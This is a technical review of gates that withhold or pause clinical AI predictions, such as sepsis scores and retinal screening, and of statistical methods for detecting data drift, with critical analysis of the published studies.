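| Identity | Patient number and date of birth match on every result; no second open record | Withhold | No sepsis score: check patient identity | Records desk |
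| Age | 18 or over, from a recorded date of birth | Withhold | No sepsis score: adults only | Model's technical owner, if this happens repeatedly |
| Setting | Emergency department or adult ward, excluding intensive care and labour | Withhold | No sepsis score in this unit | Nobody |
| Treatment | No intravenous antibiotics for suspected infection in the past 24 hours | Withhold | No sepsis score: infection treatment has begun | Nobody |
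| Required inputs | Blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, white cells, platelets and creatinine all present | Withhold | Sepsis score pending: [test] missing | Patient's nurse, after one hour |
| Age of inputs | Vital signs under 4 hours old; blood results under 24 hours old | Withhold | No sepsis score: [test] out of date | Patient's nurse |
| Range and units | Temperature 30–43 °C; heart rate 20–250; creatinine 0.1–20 mg/dL; similar limits for the rest; expected unit on each result | Withhold | No sepsis score: check [test] | Patient's nurse; laboratory |
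| Sudden change | Creatinine less than three times the previous day's result | Show with a warning | Creatinine has tripled: confirm the sample | Patient's nurse |
| Surgery or transplant | No invasive surgery in the past 24 hours; no bone marrow transplant | Show with a warning | Score less reliable after surgery or transplant | Nobody |
| Borderline score | More than 2 points from the alert threshold of 25 | Show with a warning | Score close to the alert threshold | Nobody |
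| Laboratory feed | At least one result for any patient in the past 60 minutes | Pause everywhere | Sepsis scores paused: laboratory data fault | On-call engineer; clinical lead for sepsis |
| Codes and versions | Every laboratory code and the model version on the approved list | Pause everywhere | Sepsis scores paused: software change under review | On-call engineer; clinical lead for sepsis |
| The gate itself | All checks finish within 60 seconds | Withhold | No sepsis score: safety checks unavailable | On-call engineer |

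Whenever the clinician sees no score, the message should add "Risk unknown: assess as usual" so that nobody mistakes a missing score for a low one. The last row makes the gate fail-closed.

Several rows involve a compromise. Creatinine can triple because someone mixed up two samples, or because sepsis is damaging the patient's kidneys. Withholding the score would be worst in the second case, so the gate only warns. The four-hour limit on vital signs has a less obvious drawback. If nurses check stable patients every six hours at night, each of these patients has no score for two hours in every six. Most of them will be fine, but other patients will have old vital signs because the ward was too busy to check them, and they may be the ones who most need an alert.

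The "Also notify" column matters as much as the limits. An alarm that a patient's temperature reading is out of date should go to someone who can take a new one, not only to the engineers, who can't close that gap in care.

### Combining the checks

The usual way to combine results is to apply the strictest decision, with a pause ranking above a withheld score and a withheld score above a warning. For example, a 71-year-old woman had bowel surgery 20 hours ago, and she has a borderline score of 26 and a white cell count that is 25 hours old. The surgery and the score would each trigger only a warning, but the gate withholds the score because the blood count is too old. This rule is easy to explain and audit, and the order of the checks doesn't affect the decision.

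Alternatively, the hospital can assign points to each failure and withhold the score when the total exceeds a threshold. This can catch several small weaknesses that add up, such as five measurements that are all nearly too old to use. But if a child's data are otherwise perfect, the gate will show the score unless the points for the patient's age alone exceed the threshold. The points also treat a certain number of old measurements as equivalent to a recent operation, and probably nobody has tested whether they are. A reasonable compromise is to let the checks on identity, patient age and setting each block the score on their own, and to add up points only for problems that would otherwise produce a warning.

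When the strictest decision applies, each extra check can add false blocks. If ten checks each wrongly block 1% of sound cases and their errors are independent, a sound case has a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) of passing all ten, so together they wrongly block 9.6%. Twenty such checks would wrongly block 18.2%. To keep the total for ten checks to 2%, each could wrongly block only about 0.2%.

Checks are seldom independent. A patient with no recent blood test fails the checks on white cells, platelets and creatinine together, so the total share of scores withheld is lower than the formula suggests, but the harm is more concentrated. A patient whose blood sample is lost may have no score all night. If errors instead occurred at random at each 15-minute update, a patient would miss about nine of the day's 96 scores, mostly one at a time, which would hardly matter. Hospitals should therefore measure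 how long patients go without a score as well as the share of scores the gate withholds.

### Missing results and sparse records

Data are often missing for a reason. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient's circulation, so a missing result suggests that nobody was worried. A model can learn from this, and the missing result may predict the outcome better than an estimated value would. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* argues that models of repeated measurements must account explicitly for missing values and the timing of measurements.

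If a hospital's gate requires a lactate result, the model will mainly score patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, and few of those whom everyone has overlooked. Accuracy among the displayed scores might even improve. The ImmunoScore lets lactate be missing, but it requires two other blood tests, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which the hospitals in its development data did not routinely measure.

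Prenosis avoided this problem in its validation study by testing stored blood. The study excluded anyone without a suitable sample taken within three hours of the first blood culture order. This was a fair way to measure the model's accuracy when the two results are available, but it provides little evidence about how often staff on a busy ward would see "No Result" because nobody had ordered the tests.

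Some groups have sparser records than others, so a rule that withholds scores when data are missing withholds theirs more often. CHAI calls this difference in missing data "differential missingness" and lists it among the things to test for bias. The affected groups may include patients who are new to the hospital, who cannot explain their history in the local language, or whose veins make it hard to draw blood.

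Suppose a model's score is withheld when a patient lacks a recent creatinine result, which happens for 5% of patients in one group and 15% in another. Among patients who receive a score, the model catches 62% of sepsis cases in both groups. If the missing results are unrelated to sepsis, it will catch 59% of all cases in the first group but only 53% in the second. An audit of displayed scores alone would find no difference. Hospitals should report coverage for each group and count sepsis cases with withheld scores as missed when they calculate how many cases the system caught.

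Loosening the rule for the second group would give its members more scores based on guesses. Getting the missing test done would usually be better, and the ImmunoScore's "pending" screen encourages this. Testing takes staff time, though, and some patients will have good reasons to refuse another needle.

### The image check in IDx-DR

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. The disease damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness. FDA authorised the device in April 2018 through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the decision summary, which is unusually informative because it reports what happened to the patients for whom the device gave no result.

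Staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software checks their quality before it checks for disease. It reports that "more than mild" retinopathy was detected, that it was not detected, or that the image quality was insufficient. If the quality is too low, the software gives instructions for improving the images, and staff can try again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If there is still no result, the instructions for the device require an immediate retest or referral to an eye specialist. The authorisation covers one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

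The main study enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Only 64.7% of participants completed the set of photographs at the first attempt, and 19.7% needed three retries. After the retries, about 4% still had no gradable result (the summary gives 33 people in one place and 38 in another). Without retries, the gate would have withheld far more results. Retinal screening in Thai clinics shows how such a check works outside a trial.

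Ten of the 38 people with poor images (26%) had the disease. This is close to the 24% among people with full results, so assuming that those without a result were healthy would have been a mistake. Among the people with full results, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases, or 87.4%. When everyone is counted, the share of cases found depends on the fallback for people without a result, even with the same model and gate. If clinics had treated "insufficient quality" as a negative result, the device would have detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83.2%, which is below the study's target of 85%. If they referred everyone without a result, as instructed, they would find 183 of 208, or 88.0%, though 28 of these 38 referrals would be for people without the disease.

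Withholding was also uneven across patients. The 73 people whose examinations could not be fully analysed, either by the software or by the experts who provided the reference diagnosis, differed significantly from the rest in the condition of the eye's lens, but not in average age, race or ethnicity. In a smaller study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software rejected five of the 240 sets of images, all from the same person. For some patients the problem lies in the eye, so further attempts will not help.

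Later retinal devices use similar checks. According to Innolitics, AEYE-DS, which FDA cleared in November 2022, can also return "insufficient quality". For an Eyenuk system from August 2020, Innolitics reports gradable images for at least 96.5% of the 655 participants in a trial. The 2021 update to IDx-DR specified a 45-degree field of view and a minimum number of pixels per degree. Innolitics notes that the company supported the update with software and usability tests but no new clinical data.

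### What FDA required of the ImmunoScore

FDA's authorisation of the ImmunoScore created a new class of device, software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. All devices in this class must meet conditions called special controls. FDA's order (2024) lists poor input data, missing inputs and unsupported hardware as risks that could delay treatment or make it ineffective. Manufacturers must test how much the output changes when inputs are slightly wrong or missing. They must also state in the labelling when the device may perform worse than expected, and have a plan to monitor its performance after launch and inform users about it.

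These requirements cover testing, disclosure and monitoring. None sets a limit at which the software must withhold a score, and the monitoring plan does not have to include a rule for pausing the device. Prenosis chose to require 12 inputs and to include a "No Result" screen, and FDA reviewed that design. A competitor could propose a different design, such as estimating every missing input, if its tests supported it.

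The validation study covered 746 patients at three hospitals. Seven of the 232 patients in the low-risk category had sepsis. Data checks cannot catch errors like these, because nothing was wrong with the patients' data, which had been complete enough to produce a score. FDA was concerned that such patients might get treatment too late, and the company responded with an analysis showing that the seven were less ill than the average patient with sepsis.

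Both FDA files show that the manufacturer specified a gate, and the IDx-DR file also shows how often it withheld a result, but neither file compares patients treated with and without the gate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose control points for clinical AI, each with an indicator, a responsible person and a response. They describe these controls as safeguards that still need testing, because there is little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

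### ClinGuard's variable limits

*ClinGuard*, published in October 2026, gates actions instead of risk scores. A language model drafts a step in a patient's care, such as a referral to a nursing facility, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether the step can proceed. The software checks permissions first, then whether each claim has a source in the record, whether the step follows hospital policy, whether the paperwork is complete and consistent, and whether a named person is responsible. It stops at the first failure and either sends the draft back for revision or blocks it and alerts a person. Stopping early keeps the process simple, but staff may fix one problem and then find another.

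Many automatic judgements start with a confidence limit of 0.9, which the hospital adjusts for clinical risk. It raises the limit for steps that are urgent or hard to reverse, such as a change of medication, and lowers it for routine administrative drafts. The hospital tunes the limits in silent mode, tracking how often staff override the gate and how many near misses the gate catches. If overrides pass a set ceiling, the limit returns to silent mode for adjustment, and clinicians review it before it is used again. Local staff can change a limit only within a declared range and cannot switch off the core rules. The same approach would suit the sepsis gate, where a ward with one nurse for a dozen patients might accept older vital signs than the emergency department does.

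The developers tested the software on stored and synthetic records, not in live care. They added five kinds of fault to each of 300 drafted actions, such as an invented policy number or an out-of-date copy of the patient's data. A fault counted as caught only if the right check failed on the faulty version and passed on the original, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored zero. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in real hospital records. Its checks took about a tenth of a second, less than 1% of the total processing time.

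Most misses in the synthetic records involved absent documents. The original records also lacked required documents, so the check often failed on both versions. The developers also derived the faults from the gate's rules, which makes a high score likely. They acknowledge that the test does not measure how well the gate catches naturally occurring errors.

The software approved none of the actions in these tests, partly because the stored records lacked forms and insurance details that its rules require. The tests therefore did not measure how much useful work it would let through in a hospital. The developers plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals. Each unit would start in silent mode, then move to a stage where a person signs off every action that leaves the hospital.

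## Tests on stored records: withholding individual predictions

The checks on data and intended use let through any adult whose results are recent, complete and within range, even one unlike anyone in the development data. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model with a conformal gate, is meant to withhold scores for such patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on the stored records of 515,720 patients from two health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

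### COMPOSER's three modules

COMPOSER calculates a score every hour from 40 clinical variables. Of these, 34 change during a stay, such as heart rate and lactate. The first module gives less weight to old measurements. After rescaling each variable so that its average is 0, the program multiplies the latest value by

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × h / 24)))

where h is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number the model learns separately for each variable. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a result from 24 hours ago has a weight of 0.54 and one from 48 hours ago 0.24, so an old result moves gradually towards the average. This avoids the sudden gaps that a fixed age limit creates, but it also makes an alarming lactate look less alarming every hour until someone repeats the test. A small neural network then condenses the weighted values into 40 numbers.

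The second module, the gate, compares the 40 numbers with two conformal sets, collections of past examples from septic and non-septic patients. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patients' numbers follow the same pattern and −1 if they follow opposite patterns. COMPOSER then calculates a conformal p-value for each set. If at least one p-value is above 0.05, the numbers pass to the third module, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and gives no score.

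Septic patients are rare and often have extreme values, so most of them might look unusual compared with a single set drawn from all patients. With two sets, a very ill patient only has to resemble other septic patients to get a score.

With the limit set at 0.05, the gate withheld between 14% and 28% of non-septic hours, depending on the patient group. The limit did not keep these rejections to 5%, because the conformal sets are not a fresh, unselected sample. The COMPOSER team picked the examples from the training data, using the cut-offs for missing data and prediction error that gave the best results on a measure favouring sensitivity. The limit is therefore a tuning setting, and a hospital can learn its effect only by testing it.

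### Which hours the gate withheld

The team trained COMPOSER on 80% of its San Diego patients from January 2016 onwards and tested it on the other 20%, on later San Diego patients and on patients from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Each of these three sources supplied an intensive care group and an emergency department group, making six test groups. An alarm counted as correct if sepsis began within the next 48 hours, and each alarm muted the model for six hours.

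Of more than six million hourly predictions, the gate withheld roughly 20% of those for non-septic patients and 8% of those made in the hours before sepsis. If 20 of every 1,000 predictions were made in the hours before sepsis, the gate would withhold about 198 of the 1,000, including 196 for non-septic patients and 1.6 for patients about to develop sepsis. Sepsis would follow 0.8% of the withheld predictions and 2.3% of those shown, so a patient whose score was withheld would be about a third as likely to develop sepsis as one whose score was shown.

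A nurse could easily take this as permission to ignore a missing score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting these patients by how much data is missing and whether the hidden score is high or low, so that the screen can show a specific recommendation, such as another blood test. This seems sensible, since a nurse with 20 patients would have about four without a score at any given hour.

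Most gaps were temporary, but in the median test group, 1.1% of septic patients had every score before onset withheld. At that rate, about 160 of Emory's 14,454 septic emergency patients would have received no score before onset.

The accuracy results seem to exclude withheld predictions. They cover about 4.9 million hourly predictions, roughly the number left from six million after withholding. If so, the reported sensitivity of about 80% in most groups applies only to the predictions shown, and counting the withheld septic hours as missed would lower it to about 74%.

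### How much of the improvement is due to the gate

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by a plain neural network with the same inputs. The plain network lacked both the gate and the weighting of old measurements. An ablation would separate their effects by removing one part at a time and repeating the test, but the paper's main text does not report one.

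The published figures give a rough range for how much of the reduction in false alarms could be due to the gate. For every 1,000 non-septic hours, the plain network raised a false alarm in 330 and COMPOSER in 93, a difference of 237. The gate withheld about 250 of every 1,000 non-septic hours in intensive care. If all 250 would have been false alarms, the gate could explain the whole difference. If it had picked them at random, they would have included only about 80 false alarms, or a third of the difference. The gate's contribution may be smaller still, because patients who trigger false alarms often look septic and are therefore likely to conform to the septic set and pass the gate.

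The 85% figure is doubtful because the positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If a model caught the same cases with 85% fewer false alarms, its positive predictive value would rise from 23% to about 67%. Alarms must have been counted differently for the two results, so neither is a reliable estimate of the change ward staff would notice. The AUC did improve, but only slightly, from 0.910 to 0.925.

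COMPOSER also had mixed results against the Epic model then running in San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for the Epic model. In the emergency department, the rates were almost equal (0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.05 for the Epic model), but the Epic model had a higher positive predictive value (35.9% against 20.8%).

### Detecting unfamiliar patients

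COMPOSER's gate detects out-of-distribution patients by measuring how far each patient is from known examples. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average and adjusts for variables that usually move together. For example, if haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, have a correlation of 0.8, a patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 6.3. A range check would treat these patients alike, but the second patient's results probably contain a laboratory error.

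A density-based detector instead estimates how common each combination of values is in the development data, and withholds the score if the combination is too rare. This helps when patients form separate clusters, because someone midway between typical surgical and typical medical patients may be close to the overall average yet resemble no patient in the data. However, with dozens of variables almost every combination is rare, so the detector needs a lot of data or a condensed record like COMPOSER's 40 numbers. Very ill patients are also rare, and the detector can withhold their scores for that reason alone.

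The COMPOSER results do not make clear whether its gate detects unfamiliar patients. The share of non-septic hours withheld in intensive care was between 24.6% and 27.8% in all three groups, including Emory's, although such a gate would be expected to withhold more scores at a hospital that the model had never seen. Perhaps the two hospitals' patients are similar once the model has condensed their data, or perhaps the gate mainly reacts to missing results, which both hospitals have. The main results do not break down the withheld hours by cause. Planting known errors in the records, as ClinGuard's developers did, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

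A conformal gate can also run without measuring how unfamiliar a patient is. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among intensive care patients with sepsis from their first day's data. They trained the model on patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 4,187 others from the same hospital and 10,362 from a database covering many US hospitals. Of the 103 features, 93 differed significantly between the two databases. At the 90% confidence setting, the gate flagged 29.4% of the Boston test patients and 38.6% of those in the multi-hospital database for a clinician to review, because both survival and death remained plausible. It rejected no patients as unlike both survivors and non-survivors. The nonconformity score was based on the model's own probability, which does not measure unfamiliarity.

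Yang and colleagues report errors for 10.5% of the Boston patients with the gate and 34.6% without it. That comparison overstates the gate's benefit. The 10.5% includes flagged patients in the denominator, and the error rate among the 2,958 patients who received a clear prediction was 14.8%. The ungated model also used a threshold chosen to miss as few deaths as the gated model, which made it predict death for 39% of survivors. A more useful measure is the death rate among patients whom the gated model predicted would survive, which was 3.5% in Boston and 5.0% in the other hospitals. The gate therefore did not keep the predictions equally safe across populations, even though it withheld more of them in the other hospitals.

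### Withholding uncertain predictions

Some gates withhold a prediction only if the model is uncertain, and don't try to recognise unfamiliar patients. In *I don't know*, Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025) built one for emergency triage. Their model predicts where a patient goes after the emergency department (the patient's disposition). They used 560,486 adult visits to three hospitals and tested the model on a random 56,000.

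| Setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% confidence | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% confidence | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The sensitivity in the last row counts only patients who received a prediction. If the gate withheld positive and negative cases equally often, the model would correctly flag only 58% of all positive cases at the 90% setting (0.88 × 65.5%), compared with 72% without a gate. The figure would be lower if positive cases are harder to classify. The triage nurse would have to find the positive cases among some 19,000 patients with no prediction. The gate may still be worthwhile, because the predictions that the nurse does see are much more reliable.

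Withholding can also leave a set of predictions that performs worse than the full set. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, March 2026) tested five models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model used measurements from the hospital record, one used chest X-rays, and three combined both. The gate withheld predictions with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at a predicted risk of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The AUC of the best standard combined model, MedFuse, fell from 0.739 without a gate to 0.705 averaged over different levels of withholding, even though withholding the most uncertain cases should have left easier ones. The AUCs of the other four models also fell, by between 0.01 and 0.06. The average drop is modest, but for some conditions the AUC stayed near chance as the gate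 withheld more.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame class-dependent miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks are much further from the truth for patients who have a condition than for those who do not. MedFuse's average calibration error was only 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 among those without. If a patient has a rare condition, the gate treats a predicted risk of 3% as confident and shows it, although it is wrong, but treats a more useful prediction of 45% as uncertain and withholds it. Conditions with larger calibration errors among affected patients also had worse results from the gate.

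This explanation may be only partly right, because a perfectly calibrated model can behave in the same way. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and 40 of them are ill, while 900 have a predicted risk of 4%, and 36 of them are ill. The average error among the ill patients is still 77 points, since the correct answer for each of them is 100%. If the gate withholds the 100 most uncertain predictions, the remaining 900 all have the same score, and the AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Yet the error rate at a 50% cut-off improves from 7.6% to 4.0%. The correlation across conditions does not confirm the explanation, because rarity alone would both raise the error among affected patients and make the gate perform worse.

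The cause would make little difference on a ward, because the gate in this example withholds the predictions for the 40 ill patients whom the model was best able to identify and shows a low risk for the other 36.

Of two attempted repairs, temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, left MedFuse's result at 0.705, as expected. The other, giving more weight to rare positive cases during training, raised it to 0.764, higher than the same model's 0.742 without a gate. However, it also more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.9 points, and the improvement varied a lot between conditions. All these results come from one hospital's records, so they may differ on other datasets.

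### Training a model to know when it may be wrong

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) changes how the model learns its uncertainty instead of correcting it afterwards. A language model condenses a patient's discharge summary into a list of numbers. From these, 32 small classifiers each estimate the patient's risk, and the system averages the results. Training rewards accurate predictions and adds two penalties. One is large when the system is confident and wrong. The other pulls each patient's estimated risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 most similar patients, and pulls hardest when those patients had mixed outcomes.

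The team tested CURA on five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, the database that Bai and Jin used for SCoRE. For death within seven days of discharge, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, fell from 0.008 to 0.002, and the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.892. CURA also had the lowest area for the other four outcomes. Unlike the main COMPOSER results, these include an ablation. Most of the benefit came from the simpler part, the penalty for confident mistakes, which reduced the area to 0.003 on its own. The comparison with similar patients alone reduced it only to 0.007.

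The predicted risks remained poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. CURA cut it from 0.032 to 0.015 for seven-day deaths, but only 0.88% of patients died, and giving every patient that same risk would have scored 0.009. CURA can rank patients, which a constant risk cannot, but a clinician should not read its output as a probability. Training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which pushes predicted risks up and probably explains the poor score.

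The use of discharge summaries also limits how far the results apply to a live gate. Clinicians write these summaries at the end of a stay, so a system that needs one could help plan follow-up but could not warn anyone about a patient still on the ward. Three of the five outcomes, including death in hospital, concern the stay itself.

CURA measures uncertainty by entropy, as the intensive care study does. When an outcome is rare, almost every predicted risk is below 50%, so the patients with the highest predicted risk also have the most uncertain predictions. Wang and colleagues found many more deaths among patients with uncertain predictions than among those with confident ones, and regard this as desirable because doctors would review the uncertain group. That is reasonable if the review happens promptly, but otherwise the gate withholds the score for the patients who most need attention.

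The risk associated with a missing score therefore varies between gates. It is lower than average with COMPOSER and higher with CURA. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 17.7% of the flagged Boston patients died, close to the 16.5% for all patients. Before writing the message that replaces a withheld score, a hospital should run the gate on its own old records and count the outcomes of the patients whose scores would have been withheld.

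### Reading the notes instead of withholding

An uncertain score can also be a reason to look for more information. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER for this purpose. COMPOSER-LLM keeps the conformal gate. It sends an alert for scores above 0.75 and no alert for scores below 0.5. For scores in between, the language model searches the patient's notes for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as a cough or a positive blood culture. A separate program uses the findings to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

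The team tested the system on 1,746 stored emergency visits, then ran it in silent mode on another 754 visits to two San Diego emergency departments over six weeks in 2024. All the patients had at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5. The table below gives the silent-mode results. The middle row shows results for a simpler version that estimates the likelihood of sepsis but doesn't rank other conditions.

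| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With likelihood of sepsis only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| With ranked conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The bottom row is too favourable. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if severe sepsis was first. A non-septic patient with severe sepsis in third place could therefore set off an alert that did not count as a false alarm. The simpler version has no ranking, so its 36.3% may be a better guide to what reading the notes can achieve. That would still be a useful improvement with almost no loss of sensitivity. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* reports that, in the month of records used to develop the system, sensitivity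 fell from 76.7% to 76.5% with the simpler version and to 72.8% with the ranked conditions.

This approach needs notes, so a patient with an uncertain score may have to wait for a doctor to start writing one. In silent mode, the system read unfinished notes to shorten the delay. Two doctors also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of these alerts might therefore have been useful, although the reviewers had helped develop the system.

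### Care after a withheld score

No clinician acted on the output in any of these tests. The studies usually assume that someone reviews the withheld cases, but they have no record of such a review, so they cannot measure its accuracy, the time it takes or the harm caused by delay. CURA's triage analysis, for example, counts missed deaths only among the patients the model handles automatically, which amounts to assuming that doctors miss none among the patients passed to them.

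This assumption seems too generous, given the results for the flagged patients in the study by Yang and colleagues. Among these patients, the model's 15 most important features, which included age, urine output and lactate, did little to distinguish those who died from those who survived. Doctors can examine the patient and may do better, but they would be reviewing the cases in which the usual measurements help least. Yang and colleagues nevertheless expect that review would not delay critical decisions, though only a study with clinicians could test this.

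Stored records also fix each patient's outcome before the gate acts, which is a particular problem for sepsis. The COMPOSER team identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for blood cultures and at least three days of intravenous antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a septic patient, the record would contain no such orders, and a correct alarm would count as false. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes live use, where an alarm may prompt a doctor to place the orders that later make it count as correct. If the gate withholds the score, the doctor gets no such prompt, and the patient may never be counted as a sepsis case.

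## Tests on stored records: when a change in the data should pause a model

After a sudden change, such as a doubling of alerts, staff have to decide before they have most of the evidence whether to pause the model.

### What can change, and when it shows

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, sort the causes of a fall in performance by what has changed. The change may be in the inputs alone (the covariate shift that SCoRE allows for), in the frequency of the outcome, as in a winter with many infections, or in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same results now indicate a different risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine, which would greatly overestimate them afterwards.

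A hospital can see a change in the inputs, or in the scores and alerts the model calculates from them, on the same day. The other changes show only once outcomes are known, which takes days for sepsis and at least a month for 30-day survival. Feng and colleagues suggest watching how well the model predicts an earlier event, such as survival to day 5, for a first sign of trouble. Even this is impractical for some diagnoses. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* points out that confirming them can take years of follow-up and extra tests.

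The early evidence is therefore about inputs, which can change a lot without doing harm. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture model for a year from October 2021. During that year the hospital kept changing its COVID-19 rules, and 328 of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the development data. The model's AUC averaged 0.78, within the range of its original validations, and never crossed its control limits, so a rule that paused the model because its patients had changed would have stopped a working tool.

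By contrast, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that a US Veterans Health Administration model for predicting hospital admission or death got worse as the data changed between 2016 and 2021. This combined outcome became less common, and a smaller share of the patients the model flagged were later admitted or died.

### The population stability index

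The population stability index (PSI) compares how patients divide into categories now with how they divided in a reference period. If q is a category's share of patients in the reference period and P is its share now, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Identical shares give a PSI of 0. The index is common in credit scoring. By the customary reading given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cutoff at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

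Suppose the share of patients with a sepsis alert rises from 9% to 21%, as it did in 24 US hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. There are two categories:

- alert: (0.21 − 0.09) × ln(0.21 / 0.09) = 0.102
- no alert: (0.79 − 0.91) × ln(0.79 / 0.91) = 0.017

The PSI is about 0.12, which *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* would call only "moderate", yet the nurses have more than twice as many alerts to answer. The PSI would not reach 0.25 until about 28% of patients had an alert, so a hospital should set its alert limit directly, as a number per day or per nurse.

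The customary limits also don't account for the number of patients. With ten categories, a very large reference group and 100 recent patients, the PSI averages about 0.09 by chance and exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 recent patients, it averages less than 0.001 by chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* cites work showing how to calculate a limit that suits the sample size. This solves the problem for small samples, but a test on enough patients will flag differences too small to matter clinically, as *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* points out. The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period and occupied in the other, so a single patient with a new laboratory code could set off the alarm.

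In the emergency-admission simulation, a rule to pause the model whenever any input's PSI passed 0.25 would have kept it off for nearly the whole six years. The PSI for patients' presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. Average age rose by 1.7 years over the same period, but its PSI stayed below 0.02.

### Comparing whole patients

The PSI normally checks one variable at a time, so it would miss a fault that left haemoglobin and haematocrit with their usual spread of values but stopped them from rising and falling together. A two-sample test on all the inputs together can catch this. It estimates how often two groups of patients would differ at least this much if both came from the same source.

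Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such measure. It starts from the similarity between two patients, often defined as exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between their values and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical patients have a similarity of 1 and very different ones close to 0. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference group) + (average similarity within the recent group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

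If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. It would be near 0 if the groups came from the same source. To test whether chance could explain a value of 0.18, the program pools all the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value of at least 0.18, the p-value is about 0.005.

A low p-value means that the patients have probably changed. It doesn't identify the variable responsible, and the change may be harmless.

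### Adding up small errors with a CUSUM chart

Once outcomes arrive, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can check whether the predicted risks are still right. Factories have long used such charts to tell ordinary variation from a real fault, and Feng and colleagues recommend them to hospitals. One version for calibration is

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + observed − expected − k)

"Observed" is the number of patients with the outcome in the latest week, and "expected" is the sum of all patients' predicted risks for that week. The allowance k keeps small differences from accumulating in S, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

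Suppose a model expects 10 deaths a week, k is 2 and h is 10. If the hospital sees 11, 14, 15, 16 and 15 deaths over five weeks, S is 0, 2, 5, 9 and then 12, which passes h and sets off the alarm in the fifth week. Chance could explain any one of these weeks but is unlikely to explain all five. A second chart with observed and expected swapped catches a model that predicts too many deaths. To track the size of the errors instead, the hospital can replace "observed − expected" with the latest average squared error minus its normal level.

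Feng and colleagues simulated a blood-pressure model with one new patient arriving at each step. The relation between inputs and outcome changed at step 30, and the chart raised an alarm at step 35. Real changes are often smaller and slower. Feng and colleagues also caution that a model's error can grow simply because harder patients have arrived, so an alarm on overall error does not show that the relation has changed. To tell the two causes apart, they suggest comparing the old model with one refitted to recent patients.

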